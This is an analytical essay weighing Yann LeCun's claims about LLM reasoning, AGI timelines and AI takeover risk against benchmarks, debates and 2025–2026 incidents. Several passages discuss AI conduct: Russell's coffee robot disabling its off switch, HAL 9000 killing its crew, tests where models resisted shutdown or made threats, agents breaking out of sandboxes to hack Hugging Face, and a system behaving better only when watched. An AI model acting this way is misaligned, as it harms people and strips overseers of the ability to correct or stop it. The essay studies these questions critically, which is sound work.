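
where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of eight hours does not necessarily work for eight hours, and it fails on half of the tasks of that length. If *β* is 1, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks only a quarter as long.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, uses the figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. A task that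 takes a programmer three working days requires putting steps in order, noticing mistakes and changing course. It is hard to see how a system could do half of such tasks by repeating templates, although some of them surely resemble work in its training data.

The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

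A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to read 27 hours as a measure of what an AI can do in an office. But it doesn't support the claim that LLMs certainly can't plan, because a system with a much shorter horizon still has to plan within it.

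METR also found tasks that the models did badly. When it asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. LeCun stressed a different weakness, ignorance of the physical world, but these failures of judgement in verbal tasks fit his view that skill in some areas is little evidence of skill in others.

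The most damaging evidence for "can't really reason" comes from mathematics. In March 2025, in an interview on the Big Technology Podcast, LeCun called it "complete BS" that AI would soon amount to a country of geniuses in a data centre, a phrase of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers:

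$$\det A=\sum_{\sigma}\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\sigma(i)},\qquad \operatorname{perm} A=\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

Both sums run over every way *σ* of picking one entry from each row and column, and they differ only in the determinant's plus and minus signs. Those signs allow shortcuts for computing the determinant quickly. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in *n*. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check. The training data could not have contained such a proof, because nobody had found one.

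A system that settles a problem like this can reason, by any ordinary meaning of the word. But one proof doesn't show that the models amount to a "country of geniuses", and METR's results on judgement suggest that their abilities are still uneven.

### The exception he made in Seoul

LeCun had already conceded part of this six weeks earlier. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) recorded the remark in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. In 2024, LeCun told Fridman that an LLM ends up as "a giant lookup table essentially", and he made no exception for any subject.

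Programming and mathematics are the two fields in which a computer can most easily check a model's attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in these fields, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. LeCun's exception is therefore a sensible reading of the evidence, and models may remain much less original in other fields.

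Mathematics is still an awkward exception to his argument. In 2024 he gave it as an example of thinking that has "absolutely nothing to do with language", which he argued LLMs lacked. Software is an even larger exception, since a machine that writes original programs can use them in other fields.

He also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with his long-tail argument of 2024. Perhaps he meant that developers could prevent most such answers, which would be compatible with that argument but much less reassuring.

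### Reasoning one token at a time

LeCun told Fridman in March 2024 that "a lot of systems over the next few years" would be able to plan an answer before giving it, and he was right about that. He also said that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. He had in mind his own proposal, in which the system reasons by searching among abstract representations and uses a simple autoregressive component only to put the result into words.

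Six months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to write out a long chain of working before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, so anyone can confirm that R1 is a next-token network. DeepSeek had trained it further with rewards for correct answers. R1 uses more computation on hard questions, as LeCun said a reasoning system must, but it does so by producing more tokens.

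So he was right about the timing but wrong about the design, at least for the reasoning models that spread first. Outsiders cannot inspect the leading closed models of late 2026 as they can R1, and "the next few years" has not quite ended. A system built on his design could still overtake the others, which would show that the design was better, but not that good reasoning required it.

### Robots

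LeCun expected language models to struggle most with the physical world. He told Fridman that feeding images to LLMs might improve them, but would not bring their understanding to the level of "a cat or a dog". He called the practice cheating, because developers were using language as a crutch for weak vision systems.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, chance alone could move that figure by about ten percentage points either way. The result is better than LeCun's 2024 remarks suggested a model of this kind would achieve.

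It is also a long way from a useful household robot. If a chore consisted of five such tasks, each with an independent 61 per cent chance of success, the robot would finish it about 8 per cent of the time. In a real kitchen, it would also have to cope with worn joints, wet floors and children. LeCun said in Seoul that robots would need a completely new kind of AI system that predicts what comes next and can perform actions nobody has trained it for. The humanoid test does not rule this out. It is impossible to say whether a model that passes 61 episodes understands the world as well as a cat, because he never specified which of a cat's abilities would settle the question.

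### When did he expect human-level AI?

In March 2024 LeCun told Fridman that human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which means March 2034 at the earliest. He argued that each of the missing abilities would take a while to develop, and that getting them to work together would take longer. He also thought that matching the computing power of a human brain would require 100,000 to a million of the processors then in use, and that hardware might need another couple of decades to catch up.

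By July 2025 he was giving earlier dates. In Geneva he said that machines might match or surpass people in nearly all domains "possibly within the next decade", according to the transcript on dig.watch. The shortest time he could imagine for "at least being on a good path" to human-level intelligence was five years, but he said it could be ten or more, and was probably more because the work is almost always harder than people think. The summary on the same page misreports this as reaching human-level AI "within 5-10 years", which is a much harder target.

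Even so, his forecast did change. In 2024 he ruled out the next ten years, and 16 months later he allowed that they might be enough. He did not attribute this to LLMs. The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) summarises him as arguing in December 2025 that the hardest part would be reaching the intelligence of a dog. The remarks reported from Seoul in October 2026 include no date, only the prediction that AI will advance gradually in many fields and that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear.

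None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can judge them yet. LeCun can fairly point out that people had been announcing imminent AGI for 12 to 15 years before the 2024 interview and had been wrong each time. But he acknowledged in that interview that the gains from making LLMs bigger were a surprise, and METR's trend gives some reason to expect more surprises.

His definition matters here too. If human-level AI means matching people in nearly all domains, the date depends on the slowest domain, which may well be robotics. LeCun could then be right about 2034 even if machines had long since surpassed people in more dangerous skills.

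### Are today's models still the LLMs he meant?

The leading models of 2026 were trained on images as well as text, and with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. LeCun could therefore argue that their successes do not count against what he said about LLMs. This defence is stronger for some of his forecasts than for others.

The defense that newer models are not the LLMs he was describing works best for January 2022, when he said he did not think anyone could make a machine intelligent "purely from text". A model that has also been trained on millions of pictures does not refute that. The defense works poorly for March 2024, because heknew by then that developers were adding images to LLMs and predicted that this would not be enough. R1 is also still an LLM in the sense he used then, because reinforcement learning changes an autoregressive LLM's weights but not the way it produces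 text.

LeCun's forecasts are harder to judge when a language model is combined with other software. A model that makes thousands of attempts at a proof and sends each one to a checker is doing a kind of search, and LeCun had said that reasoning needs search. He can reasonably take some credit if such a system succeeds where the model alone would have failed. But in that case his forecast was only about the model, and his listeners could learn little from it about what products built on that model could do.

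In Geneva he took the defence too far. When Thompson asked whether LLMs would never reach human intelligence, he replied that "something will get there" but that "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". If he meant that future systems will have a different architecture, people can check the forecast by looking at how those systems work. He did say there that LLMs would still be used to turn thoughts into language. If he meant that a system stops being an LLM once it becomes intelligent enough, the forecast has the same weakness as his later definition of "pure LLMs", because people can test it only if they decide what counts as an LLM before they see how well it performs.

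His statement on the Big Technology Podcast that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI has a similar weakness. Developers have never relied on scale alone, so he could attribute any success to whatever else they did. In December 2025 he made a broader claim that mostly avoids this problem. He told The Information Bottleneck that training LLMs on more synthetic data, hiring thousands of people to school them and inventing "new tweaks on RL", or reinforcement learning, was "never going to work" as a path to superintelligence. That covers much of what the leading companies are doing. Because he set no deadline, no number of failures could prove him right, although a success would prove him wrong. In July 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) still summarized his view as LLMs being a dead end, the phrase he had called fake news a year earlier.

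## Why did he think intelligent machines would not try to take over?

LeCun expects machines to become more intelligent than people, so he needs more than the limits of today's LLMs to explain why AI would leave people in charge. The reason he gives most often concerns motives. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he called it a fallacy that an intelligent system "necessarily wants to take over". He had made the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 Scientific American essay he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador.

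Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. A machine will try to take over only if it wants to dominate.
2. Intelligence does not bring that desire with it. Evolution built the desire into certain social species.
3. Machines are not a species competing with people, so they will want to dominate only if somebody builds the desire into them.
4. Builders have every incentive to make machines submissive.
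5. So intelligent machines will not try to take over.

LeCun argued for every part of this argument except its first premise, that only a machine that wanted to dominate would try to take over. He took that premise for granted. It is the one his main critics reject, and his conclusion does not follow without it.

### The orangutan example

In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador compared intelligence to horns and claws, which help an animal survive but don't give it a drive to dominate. They thought the same was true of intelligence, which is only a means of reaching goals. Natural selection gave animals the goals of surviving and reproducing. Machines never went through natural selection, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

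LeCun's favourite example is the orangutan. He told Fridman that the desire to dominate is hardwired in humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves, but not in orangutans, which are not social and are "as smart as we are, almost". The essay had also mentioned female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

In the essay, LeCun and Zador were more careful about animals than LeCun was later. They acknowledged that male elephants fight for dominance and that male orangutans occasionally fight over females, and they suggested that dominance had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In 2023 LeCun told TIME that orangutans "don't have any desire to dominate anybody". The testosterone explanation fits the facts better and supports his conclusion equally well, since machines have no testosterone.

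A single intelligent species with no drive to dominate would be enough to prove that intelligence can exist without that drive, but it would not show how often this will be true of machines. An interviewer for TIME pressed LeCun on the argument in January 2024. LeCun said that many very smart people, himself included, have no wish to be anyone's boss, and that the desire to dominate "is not correlated with intelligence at all". The interviewer answered, "But it is correlated with domination." When LeCun brought up orangutans, the interviewer replied that this was why humans, and not orangutans, were the dominant species.

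That was a good reply. If the drive for power is unrelated to intelligence, some very intelligent systems could still have it. If one system in 10,000 did, a million systems would include 100 that sought power, and those 100 would matter more than the rest. LeCun has to argue either that no systems will seek power or that better-behaved AI will deal with those that do, which is a separate argument about defence.

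Orangutans are also an awkward example because people have cleared much of their forest for timber and palm oil, though hardly any of those people wanted to dominate orangutans. LeCun described this kind of danger himself when he told Fridman that people expect intelligent machines to eliminate humanity "if not by design, simply because they don't care about us". He called the idea preposterous and replied that machines would not be a rival species and would not want to dominate. His reply addresses the fear that machines would try to conquer people, but not the fear that they would harm people through indifference.

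### Why build a machine that wants power?

LeCun's claim about incentives is more persuasive. He told TIME, "We set their goals," and added that a machine built to dominate would be useless and that "Nobody would buy it anyway". He told Fridman that future users of AI will be like managers of people smarter than themselves, a situation he said he knew well and enjoyed.

Companies do want obedient products, but they also want products that finish the job. A customer will pay more for an agent that works around obstacles than for one that gives up when it meets one, and such an agent might treat a person's objection as another obstacle. A machine can also obey its owner while harming everybody else. When TIME asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate put that goal into an AI, LeCun answered that smarter, good AIs would take it down. He did not say that the scenario was unlikely.

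The claim that machines inherit no drives from evolution is also less secure for LLMs than it was for the systems of 2019. An LLM learns from text by and about humans, a social species with ambition, rivalry and fear of death. It might reproduce the behaviour of people with those motives even though nobody set out to build them in. LeCun could reply that imitating ambition is not the same as having it. That may be true, but a machine that acted on the imitation could still be dangerous.

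### The coffee robot

The main objection to LeCun's argument is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to stay running and to gain resources and influence. The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, he thought that agents with no intrinsic interest in their own survival would still care about it to some degree as a means to their goals, in a fairly wide range of conditions. He also listed keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources as such means.

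LeCun had to answer this objection in public when he posted the essay on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed. A commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because that would end its earnings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then offered a smaller example, in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

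The mathematics takes one line. Let the coffee be worth 1 and let *p* be the probability that the human switches the robot off first. The expected rewards are

$$\text{leave the human alone: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{press the button: } 1$$

so the best plan is to press the button whenever *p* is above zero, however small. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct for this. It only has to want to fetch the coffee.

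LeCun gave five answers. The first was that the robot's interest in self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. He was right about a robot with one cup to fetch. But suppose it has to bring a cup every day for a year, with a 1 per cent chance each day that someone switches it off for good before the delivery. If it leaves people alone, it can expect to deliver

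$$\sum_{k=1}^{365} 0.99^{k} \approx 96 \text{ cups}$$

instead of 365. Disabling the human was worth a hundredth of a cup in the single errand and is now worth about 269 cups. Olds's stock-market trader has no last cup at all.

LeCun's other four answers were all safeguards. He said designers would put safeguard terms in the objective and keep a way of adding new ones. He also said any machine would be physically vulnerable, and a second machine built solely to neutralise it would win if it had similar computing resources. In Russell's example, a safeguard term is easy to write. If the penalty for harming a human is *c* cups, the robot presses the button in the single errand only when *c* is less than *p*, so a penalty of one cup is ample. For the year's work the penalty would have to exceed 269 cups, but a designer could make it enormous.

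But a penalty discourages only the harms it covers. The robot could still hide its off switch or lock the door. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there were too many such caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies would rush to make money before they had got it right. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he argued that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anybody, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

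Zador's better argument was that killing people is rarely the best plan for a robot that is not all-powerful, because they will retaliate. He compared such a plan to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural choice. Russell's example shows that dangerous behaviour can arise without any drive to dominate, but real machines may not face choices like the one he designed, where attacking the human carries no penalty and always works. In an earlier interview with Vanity Fair, which LeCun quoted in the thread, Russell had gone further and said that a machine with any goal has a reason to preserve its own existence, though that reason could be weak or outweighed by others.

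### What they disagreed about

Russell could accept everything LeCun said about orangutans and still reject the unstated premise that a machine must want to dominate before it becomes dangerous. LeCun mostly accepted Russell's mechanism but rejected the assumption that anyone would give a powerful machine a fixed objective without adequate safeguards. He said the argument mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligence and stupid enough to do that. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes will kill people: "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

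When Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM, asked a similar question, Russell answered that people build misaligned machines all the time, and gave social media software that maximises clicks as one example. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He saw this as the ordinary correction of an ordinary mistake, while Russell saw it as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a system with billions of users. Both readings are fair. The company fixed the mistake, and the software had no means of resisting the change, but by then the system had run on the wrong objective for years.

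LeCun challenged the mechanism itself only once, writing that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and that otherwise nobody could explain why orangutans do not try to dominate. This is hard to reconcile with his argument in the same debate that societies correct people's behaviour by creating instrumental subgoals, such as not stealing in order to avoid punishment. He offered this as a reason for confidence that people could manage machines too. Laws are a poor model for controlling a machine if subgoals are weak, but subgoals strong enough to keep order among eight billion people might also be strong enough to make a robot protect its off switch. A subgoal of avoiding punishment also lasts only as long as punishment is likely.

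Bengio, acting as mediator, thought the disagreement depended on whether people could handle value misalignment, in which a machine pursues the objective it was given in ways its makers did not want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing it, while Russell was not. LeCun did not adopt that figure, but it helps explain why people who agree about so much recommend such different things. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of caution even if LeCun is very probably right.

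By the end, LeCun had listed some points on which he and Russell might agree. The list said that because nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, people must be able to change a machine's objective, must do so when bad effects appear, and should have an easy way to train it by interaction. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to be an existential threat, with badly designed objectives that were "(somehow) un-modifiable".

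Instrumental convergence could explain that "somehow". A machine that expects people to change its objective can also expect to achieve less of its current one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. LeCun replied that engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, which they cannot do to a person. This is an advantage, provided the engineers notice the problem and the machine cannot stop them. Bengio ended the thread with the worry that as systems become more powerful, they get better at exploiting gaps in their objectives, while mistakes become more harmful and leave less time to react.

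LeCun also claimed, "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." Russell answered with the example of climate change, which nobody designed but many people consider an existential or near-existential threat. Fossil-fuel companies pursued profit, and the warming was a side effect. Even someone who doubts that climate change will end humanity can accept it as an example of enormous harm that nobody intended.

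### How strong is instrumental convergence?

Philosophers have since given LeCun some support against the stronger versions of the thesis. David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that fears of a takeover need a strong form of the thesis, and that none of its leading defences, including the mathematical theorems about power-seeking, establishes that form. In the coffee example, more money, time and electricity would be useful to almost any robot, but it doesn't follow that the robot would disempower humanity to get them.

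J. Dmitri Gallow, whose analysis *The Veto Variable* also discusses, does not find the expected bias towards self-preservation. Gallow concludes that one should give no better than even odds that an agent will make choices that promote its own survival. This counts against Russell's claim about any goal whatsoever. But Gallow does find a bias towards agents preserving their desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. The bias towards preserving desires bears on LeCun's last point of disagreement, because it would make an objective harder to modify.

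Christian Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim that power is useful for many goals contains some truth but may not predict much, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the agents that matter most for existential risk. LeCun expects gradual progress and competing systems to keep any machine from getting that far.

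This work casts doubt on how often ordinary goals lead to power-seeking. LeCun's dominance argument assumes that they never can, so none of this work is enough to defend his argument.

His opponents still use the instrumental version. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that Hinton had come to believe a more intelligent entity "is going to want to take over the world", which makes it sound as though Hinton thinks ambition comes with intelligence. But in September 2026 Hinton reasoned differently, saying that an AI's main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it, and that it "may derive subgoals" that make it want to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In the Facebook debate, Bengio thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to handle misalignment, but he has since become more worried. In May 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks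 extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning about machines with their own "preservation goals".

### HAL 9000

LeCun himself had explained the critics' mechanism a few weeks before the Facebook debate, while discussing *2001: A Space Odyssey* on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2019. HAL 9000, the film's computer, kills astronauts because it believes they will interfere with its mission. Fridman asked whether HAL was flawed, or even evil, or did the right thing. LeCun said "Neither" and called it an example of value misalignment. Without constraints such as not killing people, he said, a machine "given the power" will do "damaging things to achieve" its objective.

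There is no drive to dominate anywhere in this account. Russell's coffee robot is the same story with a smaller mission.

The following month, in Scientific American, LeCun and Zador used HAL differently. They said it turned on the crew "in an act of self-preservation", and treated it as an example of the science-fiction cliché that any sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive. The two readings are compatible only if instrumental convergence is true. HAL protects itself because it learns that the astronauts plan to disconnect it and concludes that this would endanger the mission. The essay leaves out this reason, so HAL's behaviour looks like an animal instinct that a screenwriter has given to a machine.

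The HAL answer does not strictly contradict what LeCun said in 2024. He can hold that intelligent machines will have no wish to dominate, that they would still do damage if nobody constrained them, and that engineers will constrain them. In the 2024 interview he moved from the orangutan example to guardrails within about a minute. But by his own account a machine without a drive to dominate can still kill its crew, so people's safety has to depend on the constraints rather than on the absence of that drive. His argument would be only slightly weaker without the orangutan example.

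LeCun also suggested improving HAL by not asking it to keep secrets and tell lies, because the conflict between what it knew and what it was allowed to say was "really what breaks it in the end". This puts the blame on the people who gave HAL its instructions, and he took the same position on real machines seven years later.

### The agents of 2025 and 2026

In the 2019 Facebook debate, LeCun said that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous", much as he had told Fridman that summer. That was a good reason not to worry then, but it no longer holds, because companies now deploy LLMs as agents that choose their own steps towards a goal.

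Some of these systems have acted against their instructions. *Instrumental Convergence*, a wiki's summary of research on the subject, lists tests from 2025 in which models from several companies resisted being shut down, and one in which a model made threats. The wiki is a weak source, and the tests can be interpreted in more than one way. A model may be protecting itself to complete its task, or it may be repeating familiar stories about machines that protect themselves. Either explanation is a problem for the claim that such behaviour appears only where somebody has built it in, though neither establishes that the model had a lasting wish to survive or take over.

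In July 2026, outside any such test, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LeCun discussed this and other recent incidents in an interview with Fortune, published on 1 October as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He had "zero concerns" about the incidents and called them "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He said they should have been in sandboxes, isolated environments that keep a program away from other systems, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

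LeCun's diagnosis is plausible. A well-built sandbox contains a program whatever its goals are, and the break-in can be explained without assuming that the machine wanted power. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible. Forlini adds that a safety researcher at OpenAI had named poor cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might cause great harm, so people who worry about AI can agree with LeCun's diagnosis.

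LeCun's diagnosis is much less successful as reassurance, because Hinton and Russell could accept all of it and remain as worried as before. "What they've been asked to do" could mean the result people wanted or the methods the agents used to get it. If nobody asked for the break-in itself, the agents did damaging things to achieve an objective, which is how LeCun explained HAL.

It also undermines his side of the 2019 debate, where his confidence depended on the builders being competent. He had said they would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and had asked why anybody would build a car without brakes. In 2026 he described leading companies whose safeguards were very bad. He can reply that the damage was limited, that competent engineers could have prevented it, and that he never recommended building agents on LLMs. The reply has some force, because a hacked company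 is far less serious than the end of humanity. But a preventable failure is still dangerous if nobody prevents it, and he did not explain why the same industry would do better with more powerful machines.

Less than two weeks later, in Seoul, he argued from AI's abilities rather than its motives. According to 박, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. That claim may well be correct, but it applies only to current AI.

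## Why did he think mistakes in AI could be corrected in time?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun said that the guardrails meant to keep people safe from AI would sometimes be wrong, that machines would then do something unexpected, and that people would correct them. He was confident because he expected the early mistakes to come while machines were still weak, and the corrections to keep up as the machines grew stronger.

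### No single event

LeCun expected the first systems with all the components of human intelligence to be about as smart as a cat or a parrot. He thought researchers would then spend years making them more capable, and would learn to build better guardrails as they went, before any machine matched a person. He blamed science fiction and Hollywood for the idea that somebody will discover the secret of AGI, turn on a machine and find it already superintelligent.

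Practice on weak systems surely helps, but a system with the abilities of a cat can't work out that somebody is testing it or talk its way past a guard. A guardrail that has worked for years on such systems is still untested on the kind of machine that worries people. Development has not followed LeCun's sequence either. The leading systems of 2026 can prove new theorems but still struggle with household chores, so they never passed through a stage of merely cat-level ability. He can reply that he had other systems in mind, but then the gradual development he describes has yet to start, and it will start in a world that already has machines with superhuman skills in some fields.

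He also thought that nobody would get far ahead, because employees take their knowledge with them when they change companies, and simply knowing that something is possible persuades others to invest in doing it. His example was AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which he said others had reproduced within three months "even without particularly detailed information". This was a weak example, because DeepMind had described the program at length in the journal *Nature*.

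The rapid spread of AI abilities would make it harder for one rogue system to overpower all the rest, but careless and hostile groups would get dangerous abilities about as quickly as careful ones. A company whose rivals are three months behind also has a strong reason not to spend six months repairing a guardrail.

Fridman remarked that gradual development "might be rapid" and that people would still be able to respond. LeCun did not comment on this, although his argument depends on people being able to respond in time. "Gradual" can mean either in small steps or slowly, and small steps leave people no time to respond if the steps come fast enough.

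### The turbojet

When Fridman asked about unintended consequences, LeCun compared AI to turbojets, as he said he had done many times. A turbojet is a very complicated machine that runs at high temperatures, sometimes for 20 hours at a stretch, yet passengers fly halfway around the world on two of them. LeCun said engineers had achieved this by refining the design over decades, not by discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. He added that makers such as General Electric and the French company Snecma had no separate group for turbojet safety, because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". In his view, AI likewise needed no specific safety provisions, only better systems.

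He was right about the decades of refinement, but he left out nearly everything that happens outside the design office. No company can sell an engine for airliners until a regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, has certified the design. The maker has to run the engine through a long endurance test, throw birds into it, and break off a fan blade at full speed to show that the casing holds the fragments and the engine does not catch fire. It must also show by analysis that each engine will have a hazardous failure no more than about once in ten million flight hours. European regulators require the design company to run an independent check of its own evidence of compliance, so even Snecma needed specific provisions for safety.

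Twin-engine flight across oceans, which LeCun admired, has a similar history. For decades American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport. The FAA allowed two hours in 1985 and three in 1988, but only for aircraft and airlines that met its conditions. For the three-hour limit, it looked for a record of about one engine shutdown per 50,000 hours of running. This is the kind of gradual improvement LeCun described, except that the regulator decided when the evidence was good enough for the next step.

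An accident in April 2018 shows how this correction works. A fan blade broke on a Southwest Airlines flight, debris smashed a window, and a passenger died. The engine came from CFM, a joint venture of the two companies LeCun had named (Snecma had by then become part of the Safran brand). The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigated and traced the break to metal fatigue. Within days of the accident, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect the most heavily used blades with ultrasound.

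But a blade had broken in a similar way on another Southwest flight in August 2016, when nobody died. The FAA proposed inspections in 2017 but had not yet made them compulsory. The order came about 20 months after the first clear warning, and only after a death, in an industry with some of the best safety institutions in the world.

The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim than LeCun's. Trial and correction can make a dangerous technology very safe if failures are visible, enough people and evidence survive for investigators to find the cause, and somebody has the power to stop further use, as when the other aircraft are grounded. In 2024 LeCun denied that AI needed any special provisions. He moved some way towards the narrower claim in Seoul in October 2026, when, according to 박, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set appropriate safety standards.

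According to the forum post *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, he has also used turbojets to argue that it is too early to worry about aligning superhuman AI. That argument is hard to reconcile with his history of the engine, because if making a technology safe takes decades, people who expect it within a decade or two should start working on its safety now.

The turbojet is also a favourable example, because it turned out well. Leaded petrol, by contrast, went on sale in 1923, doctors warned about it within a few years, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Its damage was spread thinly, took years to appear and was profitable to ignore. LeCun told Fridman that the printing press, another of his comparisons for AI, had created 200 years of religious conflict in Europe. He thought the benefits outweighed the harm, and most people would agree, but the harm was not corrected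 quickly.

### Mistakes that nobody can take back

An engine failure can kill everyone on board, but people can still inspect the wreckage, the flight recorders and thousands of other engines. Unlike an engine, an AI system might behave better during a test if it has learned that some actions bring penalties only when somebody is watching. Its makers could then think they had fixed a fault that was only hidden. A capable enough system might also cause harm that nobody could undo.

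Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, quoted Stuart Russell on this point in a reply to LeCun. Russell's argument is that a system whose objective covers only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of money between food and water, and its designers have told it to maximise food. The best plan is

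$$\text{food}=100,\qquad \text{water}=0$$

The designers forgot only one term, but the result is useless to anyone who needs to drink. Russell added that a highly capable decision-maker connected to the internet and most of the world's infrastructure could have an "irreversible impact on humanity".

LeCun told Fridman it was "ridiculous" to think that "if we get it slightly wrong, we'll die". He would presumably expect his engineers to notice the missing water in a small trial and add it to the objective. People fix most software this way, and nearly all the mistakes that AI developers have made so far, including the ones behind the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, were survivable. His answer is convincing as a reply to anyone who thinks every small error would be fatal.

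Russell's argument holds even if few errors are fatal. Suppose that one mistake in 1,000 is irreversible and that developers make 1,000 independent mistakes on the way to superhuman AI. The chance that none of them is irreversible is then about 37 per cent, by the same arithmetic as LeCun's formula for errors in text. These numbers are invented, and the real rate could be far lower. But a long record of survivable mistakes cannot show that the rate is low enough, particularly if the dangerous ones become possible only when machines are more powerful.

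LeCun once went further in a Twitter exchange, which is reproduced in the forum post *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*. He wrote that the worst that could happen was that people would fail to find a good way to make such systems safe and would not deploy them. The post objects that this amounts to a risk of zero. His claim also depends on developers knowing that a system is unsafe before they deploy it, and on all of them holding back, even those losing a race.

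Another post, *Munk AI debate*, finds a similar misunderstanding in the Toronto debate. LeCun held that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. The post compares this to fires in cities, which tend not to spread because fire departments stop them. Both sides could agree on that and still disagree about whether to pay for a fire department. LeCun's optimism is easier to defend as a prediction that worried people will solve the problem than as a reason for them to stop worrying.

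### AI police and spam filters

If a correction came too late and a bad system got loose, LeCun expected well-behaved systems to stop it. He described this to Fridman as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He relied on the same defence against malicious people.

This assumes that the police are about as strong as the rogue, that somebody notices the rogue early, that the police do not share its faults, and that attacking is not much easier than defending. LeCun's argument about how breakthroughs spread supports the first assumption, and governments and law-abiding companies will plausibly have more computing power than criminals. The other three assumptions need separate arguments.

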